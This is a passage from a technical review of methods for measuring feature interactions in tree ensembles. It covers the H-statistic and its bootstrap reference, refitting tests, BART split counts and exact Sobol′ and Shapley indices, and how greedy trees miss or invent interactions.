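There is no accepted scale for interpreting H-statistic values. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* says it is unclear which values are high or low, and *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that H can exceed 1.

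H is also slow to compute. It needs the joint partial dependence at $N$ points, each of which is an average over $N$ rows, so the number of predictions for each pair grows with $N^2$. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (Inglis, Parnell and Hurley, 2021) therefore used small samples, which make the estimates more variable. On a laptop, all pairs of 14 inputs in a boosted model took 16 seconds with 30 cases, and all pairs of 17 inputs in a random forest took 79 seconds with 20 cases.

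### How large is H without an interaction?

A fitted model seldom has an H of exactly zero, even when the true relationship is additive, because the model also fits some of the noise in its training sample. To find out what values noise alone produces, Friedman and Popescu use a form of bootstrap:

1. Fit an additive model, for instance by limiting every tree to two leaves.
2. Shuffle its residuals among the cases and add them to its predictions. The resulting artificial targets have no interactions but keep the original inputs and a similar amount of noise.
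3. Fit the full model to the artificial targets, with the same settings as before.
4. Compute H for this new model.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 gives a reference distribution for the original H. For classification, step 2 instead draws each label at random, using the additive model's probabilities.

Friedman and Popescu tried this on 5,000 simulated cases with 100 independent inputs, of which only eight mattered. The target was

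$$9\prod_{j=1}^{3} e^{-3(1-x_j)^2} - 0.8\,e^{-2(x_4-x_5)} + 2\sin^2(\pi x_6) - 2.5(x_7-x_8)$$

plus noise with half the standard deviation of the signal. The first term is a three-way interaction. The second is an interaction between $x_4$ and $x_5$, since the exponential of a difference is a product. The last three inputs have only main effects.

Their model, RuleFit, turns the nodes of a tree ensemble into yes-or-no rules and fits a sparse linear regression to the rules and the raw inputs. Here it kept 351 terms. Its average error in estimating the true function was 0.18 times that of the best constant prediction, compared with 0.43 for an additive version, so the true function clearly contained interactions.

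The search covered single inputs, then pairs, then triples, each time comparing H with its average over ten artificial datasets. The one-against-all statistic was high for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, somewhat lower for $x_4$ and $x_5$, and no higher than expected by chance for $x_6$ to $x_{10}$. In the pairwise tests, $x_1$ interacted only with $x_2$ and $x_3$, while $x_4$ and $x_5$ interacted only with each other. The three-way statistic showed that $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact jointly with $x_3$ and with no other input. These results match the formula, but the conditions were favorable because the inputs were independent, the interactions were strong, and the comparison included only two of the 92 noise inputs.

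The results were less clear-cut on real data. For house values in 506 Boston neighborhoods, allowing interactions lowered the error only from 0.37 to 0.33. H indicated that house size interacts with air pollution and the pupil–teacher ratio, and that the percentage of lower-status residents interacts with pollution and the distance to employment centers. There was no sign of three-way interactions involving house size or the percentage of lower-status residents. A joint partial dependence plot showed house values rising sharply where the percentage of lower-status residents and the distance to employment centers are both very small.

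Ten refits are enough for a rough comparison of a few pairs, but not for formally testing many. *Beyond Interaction Scores* used 100 refits and ranked the original H² among the refitted values. The smallest possible p-value was therefore 1/101, which is too large to remain significant after correction for testing dozens or hundreds of pairs, and the procedure kept no pair in any of 440 runs. To keep three interactions among the 1,225 pairs of 50 inputs, it would need about 63,000 refits, or five days of computing.

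Assuming that the reference values follow a normal distribution avoids this limit, but it produced many false positives. On data with three true interactions among 1,225 pairs, the test returned an average of 74 pairs, more than 95 percent of them false. Most of the false pairs consisted of two inputs that had no effect on the target.

### Two denominators

A pair of inputs can have a high H² even if the model barely uses either one, because H² divides by the variance of the pair's own joint partial dependence. For such a pair that variance is tiny, so H² is a ratio of two tiny numbers. Friedman and Popescu chose this denominator knowing that it would also pick out interactions with little influence on the predictions. For users who want only the influential ones, they suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model's predictions instead.

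The earlier example $(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5)+0.5(x_3-0.5)$ shows the difference. The joint partial dependence on $x_1$ and $x_2$ is pure interaction, so H² is 1, although the product accounts for only a quarter of the model's variance. Shrinking it to a thousandth of its size leaves H² at 1, even though the interaction has practically disappeared:

| Function | Interaction of $x_1$ and $x_2$, divided by the pair's variance | Divided by the model's variance |
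|---|---|---|
| AND tree | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| $(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5)+0.5(x_3-0.5)$ | 1 | 1/4 |
| $0.001(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5)+0.5(x_3-0.5)$ | 1 | about 1 in 3 million |

Greenwell and colleagues ran into this problem with a standard test function,

$$y = 10x_4 + 5x_5 + 20\big(x_3-\tfrac12\big)^2 + 10\sin(\pi x_1 x_2) + \text{noise}.$$

Five of the ten independent inputs have no effect, and the only interaction is between $x_1$ and $x_2$. In a boosted tree model fitted to 500 cases, H was highest for the pairs $x_8$ with $x_9$ and $x_7$ with $x_{10}$, although none of these four inputs appears in the formula.

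Their alternative statistic is based on the idea that an input matters more when its partial dependence curve varies more. For each value of $x_k$, they compute the standard deviation of the joint partial dependence as $x_j$ varies. If the inputs do not interact, these standard deviations are all equal, so they take the standard deviation of these values as a sign of interaction. They repeat the calculation with the inputs swapped and average the two results. In the boosted model, this statistic ranked the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$ first.

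In the AND tree, the prediction does not vary with $x_1$ when $x_2$ is low and has a standard deviation of 1/2 when $x_2$ is high. The standard deviation of 0 and 1/2 is 1/4, and swapping the inputs gives the same result, so the statistic is 1/4. But the statistic can also miss an interaction completely. If the output were 1 only when exactly one of the two inputs exceeded 0.5, the prediction would vary equally with $x_1$ at every value of $x_2$, but in opposite directions for low and high $x_2$. The statistic would then be 0, while H² would be 1.

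Inglis and colleagues kept the H-statistic but dropped its denominator. They used the square root of the average squared difference in the numerator, which has the same units as the prediction. In a model of prices in thousands of dollars, a value of 2 means that the joint partial dependence typically differs from the sum of the two variables' separate partial dependences by about \$2,000. Within one model, this ranks pairs in the same order as dividing by the model's total variance, because that variance is the same for every pair.

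They compared both versions on a random forest fitted to 1,000 cases from the same test function. With the original H, they detected the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ but also got many strong interactions among the five noise inputs. Without the denominator, these mostly disappeared. But when they made $x_5$ strongly correlated with $x_4$, the forest showed a moderate interaction between the two even without the denominator.

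The largest comparison so far supports the same conclusion. *Beyond Interaction Scores* fitted boosted trees to data from twelve functions with known interactions. On the same models, H² placed 48 percent of the interacting pairs in its top 15, while its numerator alone placed 88 percent. Of the false pairs in the top 15 for H², 88 percent consisted of two irrelevant inputs.

The paper also explains why true interactions lose their places. If $\Delta$ is the variance of the interaction and $M$ that of the two main effects on the same grid, then

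$$H^2 = \frac{1}{1 + M/\Delta}.$$

A strong interaction between inputs with much stronger main effects therefore has a low H². In one run with 435 pairs, the ten true pairs had the ten largest numerators, but only five of them ranked in the top 15 by H². The other ten in the top 15 were pairs of irrelevant inputs, whose interaction variances were at least 10,000 times smaller than that of the weakest true pair.

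### Forbidding the interaction

Another way to test for an interaction is to check whether a model predicts worse without it. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008) fit one unrestricted model and one that is not allowed to contain an interaction between $x_j$ and $x_k$. They measure the interaction's strength as the increase in test error from the first model to the second, in standard deviations of the target. They count the interaction as real if this increase exceeds three times the standard deviation of the unrestricted model's error over repeated fits.

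For this to work, the restriction must not reduce accuracy when there is no interaction, and most tree methods fail this requirement. Suppose a random forest may not use both $x_j$ and $x_k$ on the same path. If $x_j is the more important input, most trees will split on it near the top and cannot use $x_k$ after that, so accuracy drops even if the two effects are additive.

Additive Groves avoids this by making each model a sum of trees, so different trees can handle the two inputs. The algorithm trains each tree on what the others leave unexplained and retrains them in turn until the predictions converge. It starts with very small trees and gradually enlarges them, which helps it find additive structure first. The final model averages 100 such sums, each fitted to its own bootstrap sample. To forbid an interaction, the algorithm builds two candidates for every tree, one without $x_j$ and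 one without $x_k$, and keeps the one that predicts the out-of-bag cases better.

On 1,000 simulated training cases, the method found five strong interactions and one weak one among 28 pairs. It missed two other weak interactions and reported no false ones. Since a three-way interaction requires all three of its pairs to interact, only one triple needed testing, and it was a true interaction.

The method also detected an interaction between longitude and latitude in the Californian housing data. Forbidding this interaction clearly raised the error, so the effect of location on prices is not the sum of a longitude effect and a latitude effect. In records of house finches in the northeastern United States, Sorokina and colleagues found an interaction between year, latitude and longitude. They attribute it to an eye disease that spread slowly across the region during the decade the data cover.

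They also criticize H for relying on predictions where there are no data. For $x_1^3 + x_2^3$, which has no interaction, RuleFit gave an estimate of 0.024 when the inputs filled a square. The estimate rose to 0.082 after they removed all cases in which both inputs were positive. The bootstrap reference did not always correct such errors. In three of five noise-free datasets generated from $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, H was more than three standard deviations from its reference mean. Additive Groves found no interaction in any of these examples.

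Refitting requires a new model for every pair, and it can miss an interaction when inputs are correlated. If $x_l$ is nearly a copy of $x_k$, a model that is not allowed to combine $x_j$ with $x_k$ can combine $x_j$ with $x_l$, and its error hardly changes. Sorokina and colleagues therefore first remove every input that the model does not need.

Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich (2025), in *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks*, instead start with an additive model and add interactions to it. They used French motor insurance data with nine inputs, 610,206 training records and 67,801 test records. They froze an additive model of claim frequency, trained an extra term for each of the 36 pairs of inputs, and measured how much each term lowered the loss on the test data. A neural network designed for this purpose trained all the terms in one run, without a separate refit for each pair.

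The largest gain came from the driver's bonus-malus level (a rating based on past claims) combined with vehicle brand, and the second largest from bonus-malus level combined with region. H², computed on a separately fitted model, ranked much the same pairs highest, but in a different order. Some difference is expected because H² describes the shape of a model's predictions, while the loss measures whether an interaction improves them.

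The gains also depend on which terms the model already has. Once Richman and colleagues had added the term for bonus-malus level and brand, the best term to add next was bonus-malus level and driver age, not bonus-malus level and region. This suggests that the brand and region terms capture some of the same pattern. Richman and colleagues point out that their score avoids partial dependence, which is unreliable for highly correlated inputs. But as with Additive Groves, when two inputs can replace each other, the gain in accuracy from one still depends on whether the model already includes the other.

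## Split counts and exact variance shares, 2010 to 2020

Counting the splits in an ensemble takes almost no computation compared with the H-statistic, which needs many predictions for each pair of inputs, or Additive Groves, which requires fitting a new model. Split counts are the usual importance scores for Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), a tree ensemble introduced in 2010. In 2020, Horiguchi and colleagues showed that these counts can rank inputs in the wrong order, and they derived an exact formula for the Sobol′ indices of a sum of trees.

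### Many small trees, drawn many times

*BART* (Chipman, George and McCulloch, 2010) models the target as the sum of a fixed number of trees, 200 by default, plus normally distributed noise. As in boosting, each tree should contribute only a little, but BART achieves this with a prior, a probability distribution over models before the data are taken into account.

One part of the prior keeps the trees small. A node at depth $d$ splits with probability $0.95/(1+d)^2$, which is 95 percent at the root, 24 percent one level down and 11 percent two levels down. Trees with two or three leaves have 83 percent of the prior probability, and trees with five or more have 3 percent. Larger trees can still grow if the data support them. Another part of the prior keeps the leaf values close to zero. The target is rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5, and each leaf value has a normal prior with mean 0 and,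 for 200 trees, a standard deviation of about 0.018. A typical leaf therefore moves the prediction by about 2 percent of the target's range.

The fitting algorithm starts with 200 trees, each a single leaf, and updates them one at a time in repeated passes. For each tree, it computes the residuals left by the other 199 and proposes a small change, such as splitting a leaf or pruning a split back into a leaf. It accepts or rejects the change at random, favoring trees that fit the residuals well and are plausible under the prior, and then draws new leaf values. Once the algorithm has converged, each pass yields one ensemble drawn from the posterior, the distribution over models given the prior and the data.

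The average of the draws is BART's prediction, and their spread indicates its uncertainty. Chipman and colleagues checked the spread on more than 200 simulated datasets of 100 cases. The 90 percent posterior intervals contained the true function value 87 percent of the time for training cases and 93 percent for new ones. On 42 real datasets, BART with tuned settings had a median error 3.7 percent above that of the best method on each test, compared with 5.3 percent for random forests and 6.8 percent for boosting.

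### Counting splits

An input's split count is the share of an ensemble's splits that test it, averaged over the draws. Chipman and colleagues found that this score works poorly with many trees, because a large ensemble has room for splits on irrelevant inputs. With fewer trees, the inputs compete for fewer splits. On the test function that Greenwell and colleagues later used, with 500 cases and ten inputs, ensembles of 10 trees put a much larger share of their splits on the five relevant inputs than ensembles of 200 did. But very small ensembles predict poorly, so the user may count splits in one model and make predictions with another.

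*Variable selection for BART* (2013) tests whether an input's split count is higher than chance would explain. It shuffles the target and refits the model many times, which gives the mean and standard deviation of each input's count when the inputs are unrelated to the target. The procedure selects an input if its original count exceeds this mean by more than a certain number of standard deviations. That number is the same for all inputs, and is just high enough that nearly all of each input's shuffled counts fall below its threshold. The test helps to decide whether an input matters, but doesn't separate its main effect from its interactions.

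### Sharing a branch

One way to look for interactions is to count how often two inputs, $x_j$ and $x_k$, occur on the same branch. If they never do, they cannot interact, because every leaf's term in the sum leaves out at least one of them. The sum can then be split into a function without $x_j$ and a function without $x_k$.

Two inputs can share a branch without interacting, as the additive tree of depth two showed earlier. Interactions in different trees can also cancel. Suppose we add to the AND tree a second tree that outputs 1 when $x_1$ is above 0.5 and $x_2$ is not. Both trees have $x_1$ and $x_2$ on the same branch, but their sum is 1 whenever $x_1$ exceeds 0.5, whatever the value of $x_2$. A branch count would count this pair twice, although the inputs do not interact in the sum. Inglis and colleagues object more generally that shared branches mix interactions with main effects.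 Two strong main effects are enough to put two inputs on many of the same branches, since a tree that has already split on one will tend to split on the other next.

Iterative random forests (iRF) search the branches for larger sets of inputs. Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017), in *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*, developed the method for genomics, where there are far too many possible sets to check one by one. It has three steps:

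1. Grow a random forest, then grow another in which inputs with a high impurity importance in the first are more likely to be candidates for each split. Repeat this several times, so that the branches come to use a stable group of inputs.
2. For each case and each tree, record which inputs the case's path tests. Draw several of these records at random from one class and keep only the inputs that they all share. Sets that occur together on many paths tend to survive.
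3. Repeat the search on bootstrap samples of the data. The stability score of a set is the fraction of samples in which the search finds it.

In simulations built from AND, OR and exclusive-or rules, iRF often recovered the complete rule, with up to eight inputs, as its most stable result. Ordinary forests rarely recovered more than two inputs in these simulations. Basu and colleagues also predicted which of 7,809 fruit fly DNA sequences act as enhancers (sequences that switch genes on) in the embryo. Twenty pairs of transcription factors (proteins that bind to DNA) had stability scores above 0.5, and earlier work had reported physical interactions for 80 percent of these pairs. This is encouraging, but proteins that interact physically need not interact statistically, and the stability score measures only how often inputs occur together.

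Better evidence comes from plots of the data for one stable set of three proteins, Krüppel, Giant and Zelda. When Krüppel binding was below its median, fewer than 10 percent of sequences were active, whatever the binding levels of the other two. When it was above the median, the share of active sequences reached 60 percent if Giant and Zelda binding were both high. If Krüppel's effect were additive, Giant and Zelda would have made the same difference in both groups.

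### A wrong ranking

Horiguchi and colleagues tested split counts by fitting BART to data from the earlier example, $(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5)+0.5(x_3-0.5)$, and counting the splits in 1,000 posterior draws. Both $x_1$ and $x_2$ had higher counts than $x_3$, although the main effect of $x_3$ accounts for 75 percent of the variance and the interaction of $x_1$ and $x_2$ for only 25 percent. The split counts also disagree with the total indices, which count interactions in full and still rank $x_3$ first.

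One of their theorems explains what went wrong. Take the ensemble's average prediction at each value of $x_j$, which is a step function. The number of different thresholds at which the trees split on $x_j$ equals the number of jumps in this function. The first-order Sobol′ index depends on the variance of the same function, and so on the size of the jumps. To follow the product, the trees need many cuts in $x_1$, but each cut barely moves the average prediction, since the effect of $x_1$ is positive for half the values of $x_2$ and negative for the other half. The result is a nearly flat curve with many tiny jumps. (The theorem rules out exact cancellations like the one in the two-tree example. These have probability zero in BART, which draws its leaf values from a continuous distribution.)

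### Variance from overlapping boxes

Estimating Sobol′ indices usually takes simulation, but for a sum of trees the integrals reduce to arithmetic on boxes. Number the leaves of all the trees together, and let leaf $k$ have value $\mu_k$ and a box whose side along input $j$ is the interval $I_{kj}$. Now choose a set of inputs $P$ and average the ensemble over all the others. Each leaf keeps only the sides of its box that belong to $P$, which form a smaller box $R_k^P$. Its value shrinks by the probability that the other inputs fall inside their intervals:

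$$E[f \mid x_P] = \sum_k d_k\,\mathbf{1}(x_P \in R_k^P), \qquad d_k = \mu_k \prod_{j \notin P} \Pr(x_j \in I_{kj}).$$

This is a weighted sum of variables that are either 0 or 1. Its variance is therefore the sum of their covariances, each multiplied by the two weights:

$$c_P = \sum_k \sum_l d_k d_l \left[\Pr(R_k^P \cap R_l^P) - \Pr(R_k^P)\Pr(R_l^P)\right].$$

The first probability in the brackets measures how much two boxes overlap. The variance of the main effect of $x_j$ is $c_j$, and that of its interaction with $x_k$ is $c_{jk} - c_j - c_k$. Dividing these variances by the variance of the whole ensemble gives the Sobol′ indices. The total index of $x_j$ is 1 minus the variance share of all the other inputs taken together.

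In the AND tree, only one leaf has a nonzero value, so each double sum has a single term. For $P = \{1\}$, the weight is $1 \times \tfrac12$ and the bracket is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac14 = \tfrac14$, so $c_1 = \tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{16}$. By symmetry $c_2$ is the same. For both inputs, the weight is 1 and the bracket is $\tfrac14 - \tfrac1{16}$, so $c_{12} = \tfrac3{16}$. The interaction has the remaining variance, 1/16, as before. Adding the second tree from the earlier example brings in a second leaf, whose box does not overlap the first, and the cross terms remove the interaction:

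| Ensemble | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $c_{12}$ | Variance of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND tree | 1/16 | 1/16 | 3/16 | 1/16 |
| AND tree plus the second tree | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

The number of terms grows with the square of the number of leaves, but many terms are zero. A leaf whose path tests none of the inputs in $P$ has a constant indicator, so its terms are zero. Horiguchi and colleagues give an example with ten inputs, where five are unused and each of the others is tested on the paths to a quarter of the leaves. Leaving out the zero terms there makes the calculation of all first-order indices 32 times shorter.

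The formula also works for forests and boosted trees, because nothing in it is specific to BART. BART, however, also provides a posterior, and applying the formula to each posterior draw gives a separate value of every index. The mean of these values is the estimate, and the range of the middle 95 percent is an uncertainty interval. This interval depends on the prior, so it can be too narrow or in the wrong place if the prior suits the function badly.

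### Tests on known functions

Horiguchi and colleagues compared the estimates with the true indices of five functions, using 500 simulated datasets for each combination of sample size, noise and number of irrelevant inputs. The most revealing function for interactions was

$$10\sin\big(\pi(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5)\big) + 20(x_3-0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5,$$

in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ have no main effects but their interaction carries 33.5 percent of the variance. The table shows the results with ten inputs and a noise variance of 10 percent of the signal's. Each error is a sum of absolute differences from the true indices, over all inputs or all pairs.

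| Cases | Error in first-order indices | Error in pair indices | Error in total indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.336 | 0.350 | 0.717 |
| 500 | 0.079 | 0.057 | 0.134 |

Reporting zero for every pair would have given an error of 0.335 in the pair indices, so with 100 cases BART did no better than a method that ignores interactions. The exact formula correctly measured the fitted model, but that model had missed the interaction. With 500 cases, BART recovered most of the interaction.

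The weakness of counts was also clearer in the larger sample. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 70 the worst possible, the first-order indices scored 0.9 on average and the counts 12.7. For ranking by total effect, the indices scored 0.9 and the counts 4.7. With 100 cases, the indices and counts ranked total effects about equally badly, scoring 9.6 and 9.4.

### The climate simulator

En-ROADS is a public simulator that shows how policies and economic trends affect the climate. Horiguchi and colleagues varied 11 of its inputs and left seven at their default settings. They entered 110 combinations by hand, recorded the predicted rise in global temperature by 2100, and fitted BART to the results.

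Main effects accounted for more than 96 percent of the fitted model's variance. The carbon price accounted for 35.1 percent, followed by the energy efficiency of buildings and industry with 16.1 percent, methane and other gases with 14.4 percent, and economic growth with 13.1 percent. The split counts did not show such large differences. The Sobol′ indices from BART agreed well with those from a Gaussian process, which is a quite different, smooth model.

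On 37 further runs of the simulator, BART's typical error was about 0.6°F, compared with 1.0°F for the Gaussian process, but BART tended to predict too little warming at the extremes. Variance shares depend on the distribution of the inputs, so the carbon price would have had a smaller share if its maximum had been lower.

### When the inputs are related

The formula multiplies the probabilities of a box's sides, which is correct only if the inputs are independent. The En-ROADS study met this condition because Horiguchi and colleagues chose the input settings themselves. In observational data, the inputs are usually related, so the formula is incorrect and the indices themselves lose their meaning.

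If $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the AND tree are always equal, the output has variance 1/4, and either input alone determines it. So $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_{12}$ are all 1/4, and the "variance" of the interaction is $\tfrac14-\tfrac14-\tfrac14=-\tfrac14$. The first-order indices add up to 2 and the total indices to 0. With independent inputs, the first-order indices add up to at most 1 and the total indices to at least 1.

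Horiguchi and Pratola (2023), in *Estimating Shapley Effects in Big-Data Emulation and Regression Settings*, use Shapley effects instead. These work like the Shapley values for $R^2$ described earlier, with $c_P$ in place of $R^2$, and also do not separate main effects from interactions. But they are never negative and always add up to the output variance, however the inputs are related. In the AND tree, each input gets half of the variance, whether the inputs are identical or independent.

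An exact calculation requires $c_P$ for every subset of the inputs, so Horiguchi and Pratola use one random subset per input in each posterior draw, with all subsets equally likely. This weighting differs slightly from Shapley's. With independent inputs, both weightings give the same results for main effects and two-way interactions, but equal probabilities give each input a quarter of a three-way interaction instead of a third. In a test with 500 inputs, half of them relevant, the intervals clearly separated the relevant inputs from the rest. The intervals often missed the true values for a function with interactions among up to five inputs, and of the remedies Horiguchi and Pratola tried, only more data helped.

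All of these tests used independent inputs. Horiguchi and Pratola proved that, under certain conditions on the function and the prior, the estimates also approach the true Shapley effects when inputs are dependent. They left the computation for that case to future work, but suggested replacing the volume of each box with the share of observations inside it. Other researchers have changed the decomposition to allow for correlated inputs.

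## Interactions that trees miss or invent, 2008 to 2026

When Horiguchi and colleagues fitted BART to 100 cases, the model missed an interaction that accounted for a third of the variance. No calculation on the fitted trees could have recovered it. Models can also contain interactions that are absent from the true relationship. Both errors arise while the algorithm grows the trees, so they affect every score computed from those trees.

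### Why greedy trees overlook an exclusive-or

Suppose the AND tree's output were instead 1 when exactly one of the two inputs exceeds 0.5, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) function. This function has no main effects, so all of its variance, 1/4, comes from the interaction. Splitting on $x_1$ at any threshold leaves two groups in which half the outputs are 1. Both groups still have variance 1/4, so the split doesn't reduce the variance, whereas the first split of the AND tree reduced it by 1/16. Yet splitting on $x_1$ at 0.5 and then splitting both groups on $x_2$ at 0.5 would remove all the variance.

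Splitting first on $x_1$ or $x_2$ gains nothing, so a greedy algorithm does not favor either over an irrelevant input. In a finite sample, every input yields a small gain by chance, and the algorithm splits on the input with the largest gain. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) uses XOR to illustrate this failure and shows that an algorithm that looks two splits ahead can recover the pattern.

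XOR has no main effects only when its thresholds split the inputs evenly. If both thresholds move from 0.5 to 0.6, each input gets a main effect that accounts for about 4 percent of the variance, and a greedy tree with enough data can use it to choose the first split. The amount of data needed depends heavily on the number of irrelevant inputs.

Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, worked this out for $d$ independent inputs that each take two values with equal probability. With $n$ cases and an XOR of two inputs, the probability that the path for a given case tests either relevant input is at most

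$$\frac{2(\log_2 n + 2)}{d-1}.$$

With 1,001 inputs and about a million cases, the tree's expected error is at least 95.6 percent of the function's variance. A greedy tree needs a number of cases that grows exponentially with $d$ to learn the function, and random forests have the same limitation. The tree with the smallest training error would need only a number of cases proportional to $\log d$, but finding that tree is computationally infeasible.

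Tan and colleagues also identified which other functions cause this trouble. Greedy trees can learn a function about as efficiently as the best tree, except for special values of the coefficients, if the terms of its functional decomposition can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. The AND tree meets this condition because its two main effects can come before the interaction. XOR does not, because its only term adds two inputs at once. With inputs coded as −1 and 1, $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ meets the condition even though $x_3$ has no main effect. However, greedy trees need more data when a main effect they rely on is weak. For $\alpha x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ with small $\alpha$, the minimum number of cases grows like $1/\alpha^2$, so halving $\alpha$ quadruples it.

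### Forests that miss true interactions

Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*, tested how much this matters for continuous inputs. One of their functions is the product $10(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5)$ plus the sum of four other inputs, $x_3$ to $x_6$, with all six inputs uniform on [0,1]. The product accounts for about two thirds of the variance but gives neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ a main effect. Splitting on one of the other four inputs gives a real gain at almost every node, so the trees keep splitting on them.

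The study compared random forests with three alternatives. Extremely randomized trees choose among thresholds drawn at random. Random split random forests split a group at random, then make the best split in each part. They repeat this several times and keep the attempt that reduces impurity most overall. Interaction forests consider two inputs at once, and one of their candidate splits groups diagonally opposite quadrants together, so a single split can solve an XOR.

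The table gives mean squared errors on new data after training on 500 cases. The second function is $-2\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 2\sin(\pi x_2x_3)$, with mildly correlated inputs, and the third is a sum of three sine curves.

| Function | Inputs | Predicting the mean | Random forest | Extremely randomized | Random split | Interaction forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product plus four main effects | 6 | 1.027 | 0.510 | 0.418 | 0.190 | 0.154 |
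| Two sine interactions | 4 | 2.137 | 0.311 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.170 |
| Two sine interactions | 30 | 2.163 | 1.338 | 0.862 | 0.389 | 0.325 |
| Additive | 30 | 5.958 | 0.554 | 0.430 | 0.571 | 0.512 |

Random forests did about as well as the alternatives on the additive function but much worse on the interactions, especially with many irrelevant inputs. More data helped little, and on the first function a random forest with a million cases still had a larger error than interaction forests or random split random forests with 5,000. Limiting each split to a small random subset of inputs, which sometimes forces a tree to use $x_1$ or $x_2$, did not solve the problem either. On this function, considering all six inputs at every split seemed to work best.

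In *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (2023), random forests scored 54.5 out of 100 for picking out the relevant inputs of an XOR dataset, compared with 100 on a dataset whose classes formed a ring. The paper attributes most of the difference to greedy tree growing.

Geneticists had met the same difficulty earlier when using forests to look for interacting genes. Wright, Ziegler and König (2016), in *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?*, distinguish capturing an interaction from detecting it. A forest captures an interaction if it gives a high score to an input that acts through it, and detects it if it identifies the interaction itself. In their simulations, Gini importance captured interactions in most scenarios, but main effects of other variables masked them. *SNP interaction detection with Random Forests in high-dimensional genetic data*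 found that adding more genetic markers lowered the chance of finding interacting markers faster than the chance of finding the others. With many markers, forests were no better than testing one marker at a time with logistic regression.

*Combining techniques for screening and evaluating interaction terms on high-dimensional time-to-event data* suggests a partial remedy for masking. The method first identifies the inputs with main effects, then regresses each remaining input on them and uses the residuals as inputs to the forest. This removes the competition from strong main effects, but a pure XOR would still offer no gain at the first split.

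### Curves that pass for interactions

Correlated inputs can produce spurious interactions. Friedman and Popescu point out that if one input has a curved main effect, a model can fit the curve almost as well with an interaction between that input and another that is highly correlated with it.

For example, suppose the true function is $x_1^2$, and $x_2$ is nearly equal to $x_1$. Then $x_1x_2$ is nearly equal to $x_1^2$. If both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the product explains a share $2\rho^2/(1+\rho^2)$ of the variance of the square. This is 90 percent at a correlation of 0.9 and 40 percent at 0.5. Conversely, if the true function is the interaction $x_1x_2$, the sum $\tfrac12(x_1^2+x_2^2)$ explains about 99 percent of its variance at a correlation of 0.9. A model fitted to noisy data may therefore contain either form, and its accuracy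 gives little indication of which is right.

Friedman and Popescu's remedy is to multiply the gain from an input at each split by a factor $\kappa > 1$ if the path has already tested that input. If $\kappa$ is 1.2 and the path already includes $x_1$, a gain of 10 from $x_1$ counts as 12 and beats a gain of 11.5 from $x_2$. The tree then fits the curve with further splits on $x_1$ instead of combining the two inputs. Other branches and trees can still use $x_2$, so its main effect can enter the model.

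Too large a factor would also exclude true interactions, so they recommend the largest $\kappa$ that does not reduce accuracy on held-out data. This favors the additive explanation whenever it and the interaction explain the data equally well, which is a reasonable default but can be wrong. The method is also less effective against dependence other than near-linear correlation.

### Interactions in models of additive data

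Trees can produce spurious interactions even when the inputs are independent. Suppose the target is $\mathbf{1}(x_1>0.5)+\mathbf{1}(x_2>0.5)$ and the tree is limited to three leaves. If it splits first on $x_1$, it can split only one side on $x_2$. Splitting the high side gives a prediction of 1/2 when $x_1$ is low, and of 1 or 2 when $x_1$ is high. The prediction then depends on $x_2$ only when $x_1$ is high, although the true effect of $x_2$ is the same whatever the value of $x_1$. Later trees in a boosted ensemble can correct this, but some of the error may remain when training stops.

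Liu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms*, found such errors in large samples. They compared random forests, XGBoost and neural networks on twelve types of function, with 50,000 or 500,000 cases. To look for interactions, they plotted how each case's prediction changes as one input varies. In an additive model, these curves are parallel. For a linear function of independent inputs, with 500,000 cases, the neural network's curves were parallel, but XGBoost's and the random forest's showed interactions. Artificial interactions became more common and more severe as the correlation between inputs increased.

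Random forests also missed real interactions. One function included the term $\log|\beta_1x_1+\cdots+\beta_5x_5|$, in which all five inputs interact. For two of these pairs, the H-statistic without its denominator was much lower in the random forest than in XGBoost or the neural network. The forest also appeared to have an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_7$, which do not interact in the function. XGBoost generally failed to reproduce the shape of such interactions, while the neural networks succeeded. The term changes sharply along a diagonal surface, which trees can follow only in steps parallel to the axes. XGBoost was the better choice for functions with jumps. Liu and colleagues dropped random forests from the later comparisons because they predicted worst and recovered the true effects least well.

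A more optimistic result comes from Ran and Bellavia, in *Evaluating the Performances of Tree-Based Machine Learning Methods for Detecting Interaction Effects*. They simulated clinical data with 14 predictors and a continuous outcome, in samples of 1,000 and 10,000, and ranked interactions by the H-statistic. Two of their four functions had the same form but different strengths:

$$0.1 + 0.5v_1 + 0.7v_6 + 0.5v_1v_6 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1 + 0.1v_1 + 0.2v_6 + 0.1v_1v_6.$$

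The other two had three and five interacting pairs. With large samples or strong interactions, random forests and two versions of boosting all identified the most important interactions. For the first function, both versions of boosting identified them even with 100 cases. False positives were more common with weak interactions and small samples, where boosting did better than random forests. Larger samples also reduced the risk of finding spurious interactions between highly correlated predictors.

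Ran and Bellavia conclude that well-tuned models can distinguish true from spurious interactions in most settings. This is consistent with the artificial interactions in the linear example, because a true interaction can rank first even if the model also contains many small false ones. But every interacting predictor in their four functions also has its own linear term, so the simulation does not test the XOR-like patterns on which greedy trees do worst.

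### Comparing the model with refits to shuffled targets

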